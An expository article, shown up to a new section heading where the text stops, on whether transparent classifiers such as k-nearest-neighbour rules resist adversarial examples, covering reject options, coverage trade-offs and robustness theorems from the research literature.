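# Transparent classifiers as a defence against adversarial examples: what they let an auditor check, and what rejection costs

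## Classifiers with readable settings, adversarial examples and the option to refuse

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its true label is the same. Ordinary neural networks are easy to fool in this way. Their errors are also hard to explain afterwards, because a network's output depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and no single weight means much to a person.

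A transparent classifier uses a rule whose settings a person can state and which they could, at least in principle, apply by hand. For example, the rule might find the seven past cases most similar to the new one and give a label only if at least six of them agree. Someone accountable for automated decisions might hope that such a rule is harder to fool and, separately, that attacks on it are easier to spot. The rule in this example also lets the classifier decline to give a label, which prevents some errors but leaves some inputs unlabelled.

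### Small changes and wrong labels

A common adversarial example, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) use in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, is a slightly defaced stop sign that a self-driving car's classifier labels as a yield sign. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change the input. If x is the original input, the attacker may submit x + δ for any change δ whose size is at most ε.

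The size of a change depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, and "cat" would then be the right answer. The budget approximates the real condition, which is that the true label stays the same. It does so better for pixels than for the fields of a loan application, where a small change in one entry may alter the facts of the case.

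Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. An attack experiment tries only some of those changes, so its estimate of robust accuracy can be too high but never too low. Certainty about a given input requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the input's label. The certificate gives a lower bound on the robustness radius, which Wang and colleagues define as the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently.

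The gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very large. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and measured a clean accuracy of 95.36%. Under a ten-step attack using the network's gradients, accuracy fell to 0.22%. They then trained the same kind of network on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. Its accuracy was 53.58% under attack, but only 82.67% on clean images. More recent figures suggest that defended models still have lower clean accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues report averages on CIFAR-10 of 94.02% for 12 undefended models and 87.72% for 66 defended ones, though the models come from different research groups and are not matched pairs.

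How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and see the answers. In a transfer attack, they work on a substitute model and hope the result carries over. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because owners guard their parameters closely. This is less reassuring for a classifier whose owner publishes the rule so that people can check it.

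### Rules that a person can read

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN, stores its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k examples closest to it. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) showed that with k = 1 and enough data, the error rate is at most twice the lowest that any rule could reach. The settings correspond to things a person might ask about a colleague's judgement: how many past cases were consulted (k), what counts as a similar case (the distance), what the precedents were (the stored examples), and how much agreement was required (the vote threshold, or number of votes a label needs). Raising k from 1 to 7 prevents one mislabelled example from deciding a label on its own.

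A prototype classifier compares the input with a smaller set of stored examples or learned points, each standing for a class. Its settings are the number of prototypes, the measure of similarity and, in many versions, a weight for each prototype. In the image models that *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) examines, a neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers. The model then scores how similar parts of that list are to its prototypes, and a final layer adds up the scores. A person can follow the addition, but the similarity scores still depend on the network's weights. The same is true of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a hybrid that looks for neighbours among a network's internal representations.

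Decision trees ask a series of yes-or-no questions about named features. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, give conditions such as an income below 5,000 or an age of at most 20, and note that anyone can rewrite a tree as a set of rules, each a list of conditions that together lead to a decision. The settings are the features, the cut-off values and the depth. Size matters because a tree three questions deep has at most eight endpoints, while one twenty questions deep can have more than a million.

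A person can predict what changing a readable setting will do. If a lender raises the cut-off from 5,000 to 6,000, an auditor can name the applicants affected. Nobody can do that for a neural network by looking at a change to one of its millions of weights.

### Seven neighbours, six votes

When the vote threshold is higher than a bare majority, some inputs get no label, which is called rejection or abstention. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, studied this rule for two classes, in which the classifier looks at an input's k nearest neighbours and gives a label only if at least k′ of them share it.

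A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 7 and a threshold of six votes answers when the neighbours split 6–1 and refuses when they split 5–2. If an input has six neighbours of the correct class and one of the other, the wrong label needs five more votes, so an attacker must alter the input enough to replace five of the correct neighbours with wrong ones. Under a simple majority, replacing three would be enough. But replacing just one changes the split to 5–2, which makes the classifier refuse.

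| Votes, correct against wrong | Result with six votes required | Exchanges to force a refusal | Exchanges to get the wrong label | Exchanges to get the wrong label under simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | correct label | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 6–1 | correct label | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5–2 | refusal | none needed | 4 | 2 |
| 4–3 | refusal | none needed | 3 | 1 |

If v neighbours vote correctly, an attacker needs v − 3 exchanges to produce the wrong label under a majority rule and v − 1 under the six-vote rule. Under a majority, the attacker can deprive the user of a correct answer only by winning the vote, which also takes v − 3 exchanges. Under the six-vote rule, v − 5 are enough. The stricter threshold therefore adds two exchanges to the first attack and removes two from the second. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to refused inputs. A clinic that passes them to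 a doctor may be content with it, but it makes the job easier for an attacker who only wants to cause delay.

The vote count does not measure how far an attacker must move the input to change the label, because a single movement can replace many neighbours at once. Suppose the input is at 0 on a line, with six examples of the correct class at −1, one example of the wrong class at 0.5, and six more of the wrong class at 1.02. The seven nearest neighbours split 6–1 in favour of the correct label. If the attacker moves the input just over 0.01 to the right, the six wrong-class examples at 1.02 become closer than the six at −1, and the vote changes to 0–7. The classifier does not refuse, because the vote never passes through a close split. If those six far examples were at 10 instead of 1.02, the starting vote would still be 6–1, but the attacker would have to move the input by more than 4.5,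 making the robustness radius about 450 times larger.

This problem also arises outside contrived layouts. Wang and colleagues prove that where both labels occur with some probability, and under mild conditions on the data, the robustness radius of k-NN with a fixed k shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and Chow's rule

A classifier that may refuse needs two scores. Coverage is the share of inputs it labels, and selective accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 760 of those right. Its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 95%. Suppose also that it would have got 120 of the other 200 right, so its accuracy without refusals would be 88%. The refusals then prevented 80 errors but lost 120 correct answers. Selective accuracy alone does not show that loss, and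 a classifier can score very well on it by answering only the easiest inputs. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) treat the trade-off between the two scores as the central design problem.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic rule for when a classifier should refuse to answer. The rule sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for a refusal at some smaller number c, and the classifier answers only when the most likely label has a probability above 1 − c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is smaller than c exactly when p is above 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier answers only when the probability is above 0.8.

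The six-vote rule can be read in the same terms if the share of votes stands in for the probability. Six out of seven is about 0.86 and five out of seven about 0.71, so answering at six votes and refusing at five makes sense when the penalty for a refusal is between one seventh and two sevenths of the penalty for an error. Tomek (1976), in *A Generalization of the k-NN Rule*, derived the general relation between the number of neighbours, the number of votes and the probability threshold. But seven votes give only a rough estimate of a probability, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that used remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. An attacker makes this worse, because the vote share estimates how often a label is right for naturally occurring inputs, and the attacker chooses the input.

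In 2021, Pang and colleagues let an ordinarily trained network refuse to answer when its confidence was low, with the threshold set to discard at most 5% of its correct answers. Refusal raised accuracy on the answered inputs from 95.36% to 98.40% for clean images, but it did not help under attack, where accuracy went from 0.22% to 0.18%. Ordinarily trained networks tend to be about as confident on adversarial inputs as on clean ones. With an adversarially trained network, refusal raised accuracy under attack modestly, from 53.58% to 57.23%.

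They also argue that a classifier should reject the inputs it would misclassify, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Adversarially trained networks label more than half of the adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 correctly, so a detector that rejected every adversarial input would reject many that the network gets right.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the classes overlap or the model fits badly, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data, and they list adversarial examples among the possible sources of novelty. A 5–2 vote indicates ambiguity, but vote counts can miss novelty, because an input far from every stored example still has seven nearest neighbours, and these may well agree 7–0. To catch such an input, the classifier needs a further setting, such as a distance beyond which a neighbour does not count. A person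 can read and question this setting too.

### What an auditor would want to know

"Easier to audit" can mean several things, and a classifier may do well on one and badly on another. It helps to split the word into three questions:

1. Why did this input get this label?
2. What is the smallest change that would alter the label?
3. Would a person checking the decision notice an attack?

To see why an input received its label, an auditor can check the neighbours and their votes in k-NN, the path from the first question to the endpoint in a tree, or the list of similarities in a prototype model. These are the actual grounds of the decision, not a reconstruction after the fact. However, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) object in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that seven neighbours with hundreds of features each may be too much for anyone to take in.

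A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by showing a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan with an income of 5,000 instead of 4,900. The distance to the closest such input is the robustness radius, the smallest change that alters the label. An applicant can therefore use the explanation to learn how much more to earn, but an attacker can use it to learn how much income to misreport. An applicant who reports another 100 without earning it has made an adversarial example, because the input has changed but the true income has not.

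Noticing an attack depends on people as well as on the classifier. On the earlier line with the far examples at 1.02, the auditor sees seven genuine training examples after the attack, all voting for the same label. The record is accurate and complete, and it looks more convincing than the 6–1 vote before the attack. The auditor could become suspicious only by comparing the input with its neighbours and finding the resemblance poor. Baniecki and Biecek give some reason to doubt that such comparisons are reliable. They replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with pictures of cars, and it still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. The model's similarity scores had little to do with what looks similar to a person. They tampered with the model rather than its inputs, so this isn't direct evidence about adversarial examples, but an auditor who checks similarities by eye relies on the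 model's scores matching human judgement, and in this experiment they didn't.

Researchers disagree about whether transparency and robustness are related. Some think transparency helps, because a model that must use features people understand has less room to rely on accidental patterns. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, report support for this from models that recognise emotion in music. Others think transparency is irrelevant, because robustness depends on the data and the settings. For example, *k*-NN is about as easy to state with a small *k* as with a large one, yet Wang and colleagues find very different robustness in the two cases. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also notes that the features of robust models often make sense to people in images but not in some other kinds of data.

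Some argue that transparency helps attackers, who can read the rule as well as an auditor can. They tend to mean disclosure more than readability, since a bank can use a small decision tree and keep it secret. Zhong and colleagues want models that are readable but secret, because truthful explanations make it easier for an outsider to copy a model by querying it. Fenaux and colleagues find that even knowing whether a model has a defence can help an attacker. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, attackers who worked on a defended substitute did on average at least 4.61 percentage points more damage than those who worked on an undefended one.

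## Theorems on when nearest-neighbour rules resist attack

Nearest-neighbour rules are simple enough that researchers can in some cases prove an attack must fail. The proofs cover white-box attacks, so an owner can publish the rule and the training data without weakening the guarantee. The guarantees depend on whether the classes overlap and how many training examples there are.

### The margin bound

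Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove the basic result for 1-NN, the case k = 1. Let a be the distance from an input to the nearest training example of the right class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Suppose that b exceeds a by more than some margin δ. (Here δ is a difference between two distances, and v is the attacker's change.) Then no ℓ2 change shorter than δ/2 can alter the label. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which is the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

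1. The attacker moves the input by v, whose length is less than δ/2.
2. The distance to the nearest example of the right class grows by at most the length of v, so it is still below a + δ/2.
3. The distance to each example of another class shrinks by at most the length of v, so it is still above b − δ/2.
4. Because b is greater than a + δ, b − δ/2 is greater than a + δ/2. An example of the right class is therefore still the closest, and the label stands.

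If the nearest example with the correct label is 3 away from an input and the nearest with a wrong label is 5 away, no change shorter than 1 can alter the predicted label. This bound is exact when the two examples lie on opposite sides of the input, and conservative in other layouts. For example, if the directions to the two examples are at right angles and there are no other examples, an attacker has to move the input by about 1.37.

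The same steps work for a seven-neighbour majority vote between two classes if a and b are the distances to the fourth-nearest example of each class. On the line in the previous section, the fourth-nearest right example was at distance 1 and the fourth-nearest wrong one at 1.02, which gives a margin of 0.02 and a certificate of 0.01. With the far cluster at 10, the margin was 9 and the certificate 4.5. The vote was 6–1 both times, so an auditor who wants to know how hard a decision is to overturn should also ask for these two distances, which the classifier can compute from the same stored examples.

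### Classes with a gap between them

The margin bound covers one input at a time. To cover a whole data set, Hagai and Weiss assume a gap g between two classes, meaning that every possible input of one class is at least g away from every possible input of the other. A training example is at distance 0 from itself and at least g from the other class, so its label stays the same under any change shorter than g/2. This result is not trivial, even though the classifier has stored the answer, because small changes can make adversarially trained networks mislabel their own training images.

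A new input lies some distance t from its nearest training example of the correct class, so its margin may be only g − t and its certificate only (g − t)/2. With a gap of g = 2, the certificate may be only 0.75 when t = 0.5, and there may be none once t reaches 2. As the training set grows, t shrinks towards 0 and the certificate approaches g/2, which is why the guarantee for test inputs needs unlimited data. The theorem gives no number of examples that would be enough.

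The bound uses ℓ2 distance, so applying it to ℓ∞ attacks requires a large gap between classes. An attacker who may change each of N features by up to ε can produce an ℓ2 change of length ε√N, so the classes must be 2ε√N apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, the usual limit of 8/255 per value allows an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, and the required gap is about 3.48.

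Hagai and Weiss argue that if an attack budget ε is too small to change any true label, there must be a gap between the classes. If every point within ε of a dog picture shows a dog, and every point within ε of a cat picture shows a cat, then no point is within ε of both, and the two pictures are at least 2ε apart. The assumption is reasonable for clear photographs, where the pixels more or less determine the label. It fails for loan applications, however small the budget, because two applicants can submit identical forms and only one of them default.

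### Overlapping classes and the size of k

Wang and colleagues prove that, where classes overlap, k-NN with a fixed k loses its robustness as data accumulate. They do so by finding small patches of the training set with unrepresentative labels. Suppose that, everywhere near some input, 90% of cases have label A and 10% have label B. The area around the input can be divided into many small patches, each with its own k examples. As the training set grows, so does the number of patches, and eventually the k examples in some patch will all have label B by chance. An attacker can then move the input into that patch so that it is classified as B.

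With k = 1, 29 patches give a 95% chance of at least one such patch. The same chance takes about 3,000 patches with k = 3 and about 30 million with k = 7. A larger fixed k delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because the number of patches within any given distance grows with the data. A vote threshold doesn't help in this limit, because the neighbours in the patch all have the same label.

A classifier can be fairly accurate without being robust. In the 90–10 example, 1-NN with unlimited data has a robustness radius of zero but is still right 82% of the time, and no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time.

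The remedy is to let k grow with the training set. Wang and colleagues prove that k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier if k grows on the order of √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of training examples. The Bayes classifier always gives the more probable label, so it is the most accurate rule possible. With that many neighbours, the vote share is close to the true probability in every neighbourhood at once, which removes the small regions where the vote is wrong by chance. They leave open whether slower growth would be enough.

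The table evaluates the expression for actual data set sizes, using natural logarithms and a constant of 1. The first three rows are data sets from the paper's experiments. The last uses two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes because the theorem covers only two-class problems.

| Data | Features (d) | Training examples (n) | √(dn log n) | As a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, a synthetic set | 2 | 2,000 | 174 | 9% |
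| Abalone, measurements of shellfish | 7 | 500 | 147 | 29% |
| MNIST, handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 2,000 | 3,452 | 173% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 3,072 | 10,000 | 16,821 | 168% |

For both image sets, the expression gives a number of neighbours, k, larger than the number of training examples, n. Even k = n would be useless, because the classifier would then give every input the most common label. With 784 features, the training set would need around 150 million examples for k to fall to 1% of it. These figures indicate only rough scale, because the theorem also includes an unspecified constant and divides by a quantity that shrinks towards zero.

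Where the number is feasible, it still costs some transparency, since nobody is likely to check 174 precedents one by one.

### Removing conflicting examples

Wang and colleagues consider such values of k too high to use, and propose cleaning the training set and then applying 1-NN. For each training example, their algorithm counts its neighbours' labels and records a confident label only if one label has a clear majority. It protects the example if its own label matches its confident label and every training example within distance r has the same confident label. It then keeps all the protected examples, plus as many others as it can without leaving two differently labelled examples within r of each other.

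With the experimental settings and 2,000 examples, the vote uses about 157 neighbours and requires more than 95% of them to agree. This vote happens once, during data preparation, and each later decision still depends on a single training example. With enough data, the cleaned classifier has a robustness radius close to r in well-populated regions, provided that one label stays clearly more probable throughout a neighbourhood slightly wider than r, whereas ordinary 1-NN needs that label to be certain.

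Like the growing k, this method is meant to match the Bayes classifier's robustness, which may be very low. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, describe data in which the more probable label keeps switching over distances shorter than r. The Bayes classifier switches with it, so every input has a point within distance r that the classifier labels differently, and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same label has a robust accuracy of one half on these data.

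Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, had already defined a better target, the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy possible when the perturbation budget is r. It is built from one region for each class. The regions must be at least 2r apart and, subject to that, contain as many correctly labelled inputs as possible. The classifier then gives each region's label to everything within r of it. The regions must be 2r apart because a classifier that is robust at an input gives the same label to the whole ball of radius r around it, and balls with different labels can't overlap. Every classifier's robust regions meet this constraint, so none can have higher robust accuracy than the r-optimal classifier. When r = 0, the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier.

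For example, suppose that 50% of inputs lie at 0 on a line and belong to class A, 20% lie at 1 and belong to class B, and 30% lie at 10 and also belong to B. Let the attack radius r be 2. The Bayes classifier labels every input correctly, but its robust accuracy is only 30% because the attacker can move inputs from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The r-optimal classifier labels the inputs at both 0 and 1 as A. It misclassifies the 20% at 1, but its clean and robust accuracy are both 80%.

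Because the true distribution is unknown, Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to the training set. Their defence, adversarial pruning, deletes as few examples as possible so that differently labelled ones are at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. To choose the deletions, it looks for the smallest set that includes at least one example from every differently labelled pair less than 2r apart. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm does this efficiently. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, but a simple greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. Deleting more examples than necessary loses training data but still leaves the required separation.

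1-NN on the pruned set protects every remaining training example against changes smaller than r, by the argument for classes with a gap. An auditor can also check the list of deletions for correctly labelled examples, such as the group at 1 in the example above, which pruning would delete. If those were real applicants, the classifier would have become more robust by discarding a minority of genuine cases.

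### When the training method matters

Yang and colleagues tested pruning but did not prove that it reaches the r-optimal classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that it does for two classes. They call a method r-consistent if, with enough data, its robust accuracy at any budget slightly below r comes as close as desired to the best possible at r.

When the classes are more than 2r apart, a method that labels inputs by a weighted vote of training examples is r-consistent if distant examples lose all their weight as the data grow. This must hold even at the worst point the attacker could choose near the input. Nearest neighbours meet the condition whenever k/n tends to zero as n grows, so k = 1 is enough. If the classes overlap, the same is true after pruning, which deletes some training examples. Nearest neighbours therefore need a very large k only when the classes overlap and the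 data are not pruned.

Histogram classifiers fail the condition. They divide the input space into boxes and give each box the majority label of the examples inside it, which a person can follow at least as easily as a nearest-neighbour vote. In an example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 on a line and the other lies between 0.5 and 1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives an example, so the classifier gives it a default label, here the second class. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can push any input between 0.15 and 0.25 into the empty box. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy stays at 80% no matter how much training data is added, while 1-NN approaches 100%.

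The difference was larger on noise-free half-moons. As the training set grew, 1-NN's robust accuracy rose towards 100% and the histogram's fell to about 50%. Both rules are transparent and were trained on the same well-separated data, so transparency and separation were not enough to make a classifier robust. The rule also has to give sensible labels where there are no examples.

### Optimal rates and the position of the boundary

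The consistency theorems promise that some amount of data is enough without giving the amount. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how fast the best possible method can improve. They measure adversarial excess risk, the error rate under the worst ℓ2 attack of size r minus the error rate of the Bayes classifier with no attack. Their result covers two classes and d features scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it needs four assumptions about η(x), the probability of the first class at input x, and about where inputs fall:

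- **Smoothness.** Along feature j, a step of length t changes η by at most L·t^βⱼ, for a fixed L, when βⱼ is at most 1. For larger βⱼ, the derivatives of η along that feature are bounded and the last of them obeys a similar limit.
- **Few ambiguous inputs.** The share of inputs with η within t of one half is at most C·t^α, for some positive α and a sufficiently large constant C.
- **Even coverage.** The density of inputs lies between two positive constants everywhere in the feature space.
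- **Compatible exponents.** If β̄ is the harmonic mean of the βⱼ, then αβ̄ is at most d. Also, α times the largest βⱼ, or times 1 if that is smaller, is at most 1.

Under these assumptions, the smallest excess risk that any method can guarantee is, up to constant factors, the sum of two terms. The first is n^(−β̄(1 + α)/(2β̄ + d)), which falls as data accumulate. The second comes from the attack and does not depend on n. It is r^(β₋(1 + α)/(β₋ + 1)) when αβ₋ < 1, where β₋ is the smallest βⱼ. Otherwise it is proportional to r, with an extra logarithmic factor when αβ₋ = 1 and β₋ > 1.

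If every βⱼ is 1 and α is one half, halving the first term requires four times as much data with one feature and 256 times as much with ten. The second term is then r^0.75, and no amount of data reduces it. In the worst case, it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

The attack term comes from how a classifier handles small regions where the more probable label briefly changes. It can keep such a region, which leaves inputs near the boundary open to attack, or give the region the surrounding label and accept some errors on unperturbed inputs. With β = 1 and ignoring constants, removing the region causes less total error when it is narrower than about √r. At r = 0.01, that width is about 0.1, ten times the distance an attacker can move an input.

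Erasing islands lowers clean accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is sometimes unavoidable. If β₋ is at most 1 and αβ₋ is below 1, then for some range of attack sizes no method can achieve both the best rate for clean error and the best rate under attack. The penalty may be mild. In their one-feature example, with r equal to 1/√n, requiring the best clean rate multiplies the risk under attack by a factor of order n^(1/24), or about 1.8 at a million examples if constants are ignored.

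The method that attains these rates cuts the feature space into boxes and fits a polynomial in each, so it is not k-NN. Zhang and colleagues tested it on breast-cancer data with three features. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, the error was 6.4% for their method, 8.9% for k-NN after adversarial pruning and 9.6% for the cleaned 1-NN. Three features should suit nearest neighbours, so the comparison suggests that nearest-neighbour rules with consistency guarantees can still have noticeably higher error than another method on a few hundred cases.

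In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study how far the decision boundary moves when a classifier is as robust as possible. Their robust classifier minimises error under attack among all two-class rules, so it is essentially the r-optimal classifier. They assume that inputs can occur everywhere and that each class's density is continuous and changes at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary. The difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The boundary may have corners but not cusps.

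Then, within any bounded region, the robust and the Bayes decision regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times √r. If the boundary is also smooth, with no corners in the ℓ2 case, this distance is at most a constant times r. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was r^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. For 784 features and r = 0.01, that bound is 0.994, which allows the boundary to move almost anywhere. The new exponents don't depend on the number of features, although the constants typically do.

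They also prove a version for finite data, under the stronger assumption that both labels have some minimum density throughout a bounded region. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about r^(−1.5d) examples for a boundary with corners and slightly more than r^(−2d) for a smooth one. With three features and r = 0.1, these come to roughly 30,000 and a million examples. With 784 features and the same r, even the smaller figure has more than a thousand digits.

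### Images and finite data

The margin bound holds for any image and any training set, but it guarantees no robustness for an image without a margin. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Hagai and Weiss found that 1-NN was fully robust on its training images but had a robust accuracy of only 53% on test images at the same ℓ2 budget. A new photograph is usually far, in pixel distance, from every stored photograph of its class. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on pixels, and their theorem gives no estimate of how many more training images would close the gap.

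It is also hard to know which theorem applies. The separation results need an empty space between the classes, while both 2026 papers assume that inputs can occur everywhere in the region they study. Photographs don't occur everywhere in the space of possible images. For example, no photograph of a dog looks like random static. But a finite sample can't prove that two classes are separated either. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images is only an upper bound on the true gap, because the next image may fall in between.

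One remedy is to use fewer or better features. Yang and colleagues reduced their images to 25 numbers before pruning, and Hagai and Weiss suggest 1-NN on features other than pixels. The margin bound then applies to changes in those features rather than to changes in pixels. A guarantee about pixels also requires a proof of how far a small change to the image can move its features. If a neural network computes the features, that proof depends on the network's weights, which the list of neighbours does not show.

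## Theorems on what a classifier gains by refusing to answer

A neural network can turn a tiny change to an image into a large change in the features that a nearest-neighbour rule compares. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) asks what a classifier can do if nothing limits how far the features move. It proves that a classifier that may refuse to answer can withstand such attacks, but one that must always answer cannot. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that the option to refuse at most doubles the size of the attack a classifier can withstand, which seems to contradict the first result. Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about what the defender knows about the attack.

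### Nearest neighbour with a distance limit

Balcan and colleagues' classifier is 1-NN with two extra settings, σ and τ:

1. Before use, delete every training example that lies closer than σ to an example of another class.
2. For a new input, find the nearest remaining training example.
3. If it is closer than τ, give its label. Otherwise refuse.

The setting τ handles inputs far from everything in the training set, which vote counts do not detect. The setting σ serves a similar purpose to adversarial pruning but is cruder, because it deletes both members of every conflicting pair. If one mislabelled picture were within σ of 500 correctly labelled ones, all 501 would be deleted.

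### An attacker with a random direction

The attacker may move an input's features any distance, but only within a randomly chosen subspace. A one-dimensional subspace is a line through the input's features, and a two-dimensional one is a plane through them. The attacker knows the classifier, the input, the true label and the subspace. The defender must choose the classifier before the subspace is drawn. The true label is assumed to stay the same, because the large movement in features comes from a small change to the original input.

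The model also fits some cases without a neural network. Balcan and colleagues describe a public rating of employers that uses the ratio of managers to associates. A company can give itself almost any ratio by changing job titles, without changing anyone's pay or duties. The rating's designers may not know in advance which features companies can change.

### Why a classifier that always answers loses

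Take any classifier that labels every point in feature space, and any small number δ. Balcan and colleagues prove that for at least one class, and for all but a share δ of that class's inputs, a random direction leads to a wrong label with probability at least 1/2 − δ. It makes no difference how well separated the classes are. The proof compares volumes:

1. Draw a ball around the origin of feature space, so large that nearly all natural inputs lie close to its centre relative to its radius.
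2. The classifier labels the whole ball, so some class covers at most half of its volume. Call this class A.
3. Take an input of class A and draw a ball of the same size around it. The two balls overlap almost completely, so a random point in the new ball has a label other than A with probability at least 1/2 − δ.
4. The direction from the input to that random point is itself uniformly random. In about half of all directions or more, then, there is a wrongly labelled point somewhere along the way, and the attacker can travel as far as it takes.

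Moving the boundary only changes which class is easy to attack. A designer could confine class B to small regions around its training examples, which would make class A hard to attack, but then almost every direction from a B input would lead out of its region and into A.

Linear classifiers do even worse. They score each class by a weighted sum of the features and choose the highest. Far enough along a line, the classifier chooses the class whose score rises fastest, and far enough in the opposite direction it chooses the class whose score rises slowest. These classes differ, so at least one is wrong, and an attacker who can move the input that far in either direction always succeeds.

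The result depends on the direction being random. A classifier that always answers can withstand an attacker who can change only one named feature, but by any amount. Suppose every input of one class has the features (1, 1, 1) and every input of the other has (−1, −1, −1). A rule that takes the majority of the three signs still classifies correctly after any change to a single feature, whereas moving an input in a random direction changes all three features at once.

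### Why the distance limit helps

To fool the thresholded rule, the attacker has to move the input within τ of a training example of another class. Anywhere else, the rule either gives the correct label or refuses to answer. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training example of another class, n₂ the number of features and m the number of training examples. If the attacker can move the input only along one random line, the chance that the line passes within τ of a given wrong-class example is at most (τ/r)^(n₂ − 1). Adding up these chances over the training set shows that the attacker succeeds with probability at most m(τ/r)^(n₂ − 1).

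With 50,000 training examples and 512 features, this limit is below 1% when τ is 0.97r. When τ is 0.98r, it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. With so many features, the guarantee depends almost entirely on whether a wrong-class example lies within about τ of the input. With ten features, even τ = 0.5r gives a limit of about 98, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The guarantee therefore suits the long feature lists that networks produce much better than the short ones a person could read.

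More training data can also hurt, because with enough examples every line out of the input passes through a ball of radius τ around one of them. Balcan and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the examples in that case.

A subspace with more dimensions lets the attacker get closer. If it has n₃ dimensions, it typically passes at a distance of about r√(1 − n₃/n₂) from an example that is r away. When n₃ is half of n₂, this is about 0.71r, so τ has to be well below that. The bound in the latest version is

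m(cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃) + m·c₀^(n₂ − n₃),

where c and c₀ are unspecified constants and c₀ is below 1. An earlier version, *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, printed the bound without the second term. The correction matters a little, because the second term does not contain τ, and so lowering the threshold cannot bring this bound to zero. A sharper theorem in the same paper avoids the problem. Its bound is proportional to m(τ/r)^(n₂ − n₃), with a factor that depends only on the two dimensions.

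The weakest assumption is probably that the subspace is random. Balcan and colleagues relax it by allowing some subspaces to be likelier than others, provided that the probability density never exceeds a limit κ. The bound then grows at most in proportion to κ. But training pushes a network's features apart in the directions that distinguish the classes, and those may be the same directions in which an attacker can move them, in which case κ could be huge. Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction and offer the rule as an addition to a finished network whose features attackers can still move too far.

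The theorem also counts only wrong labels as successes for the attacker. Every line eventually leaves all the balls around the training examples, so this attacker can force a refusal on any input.

### How many natural inputs the rule refuses

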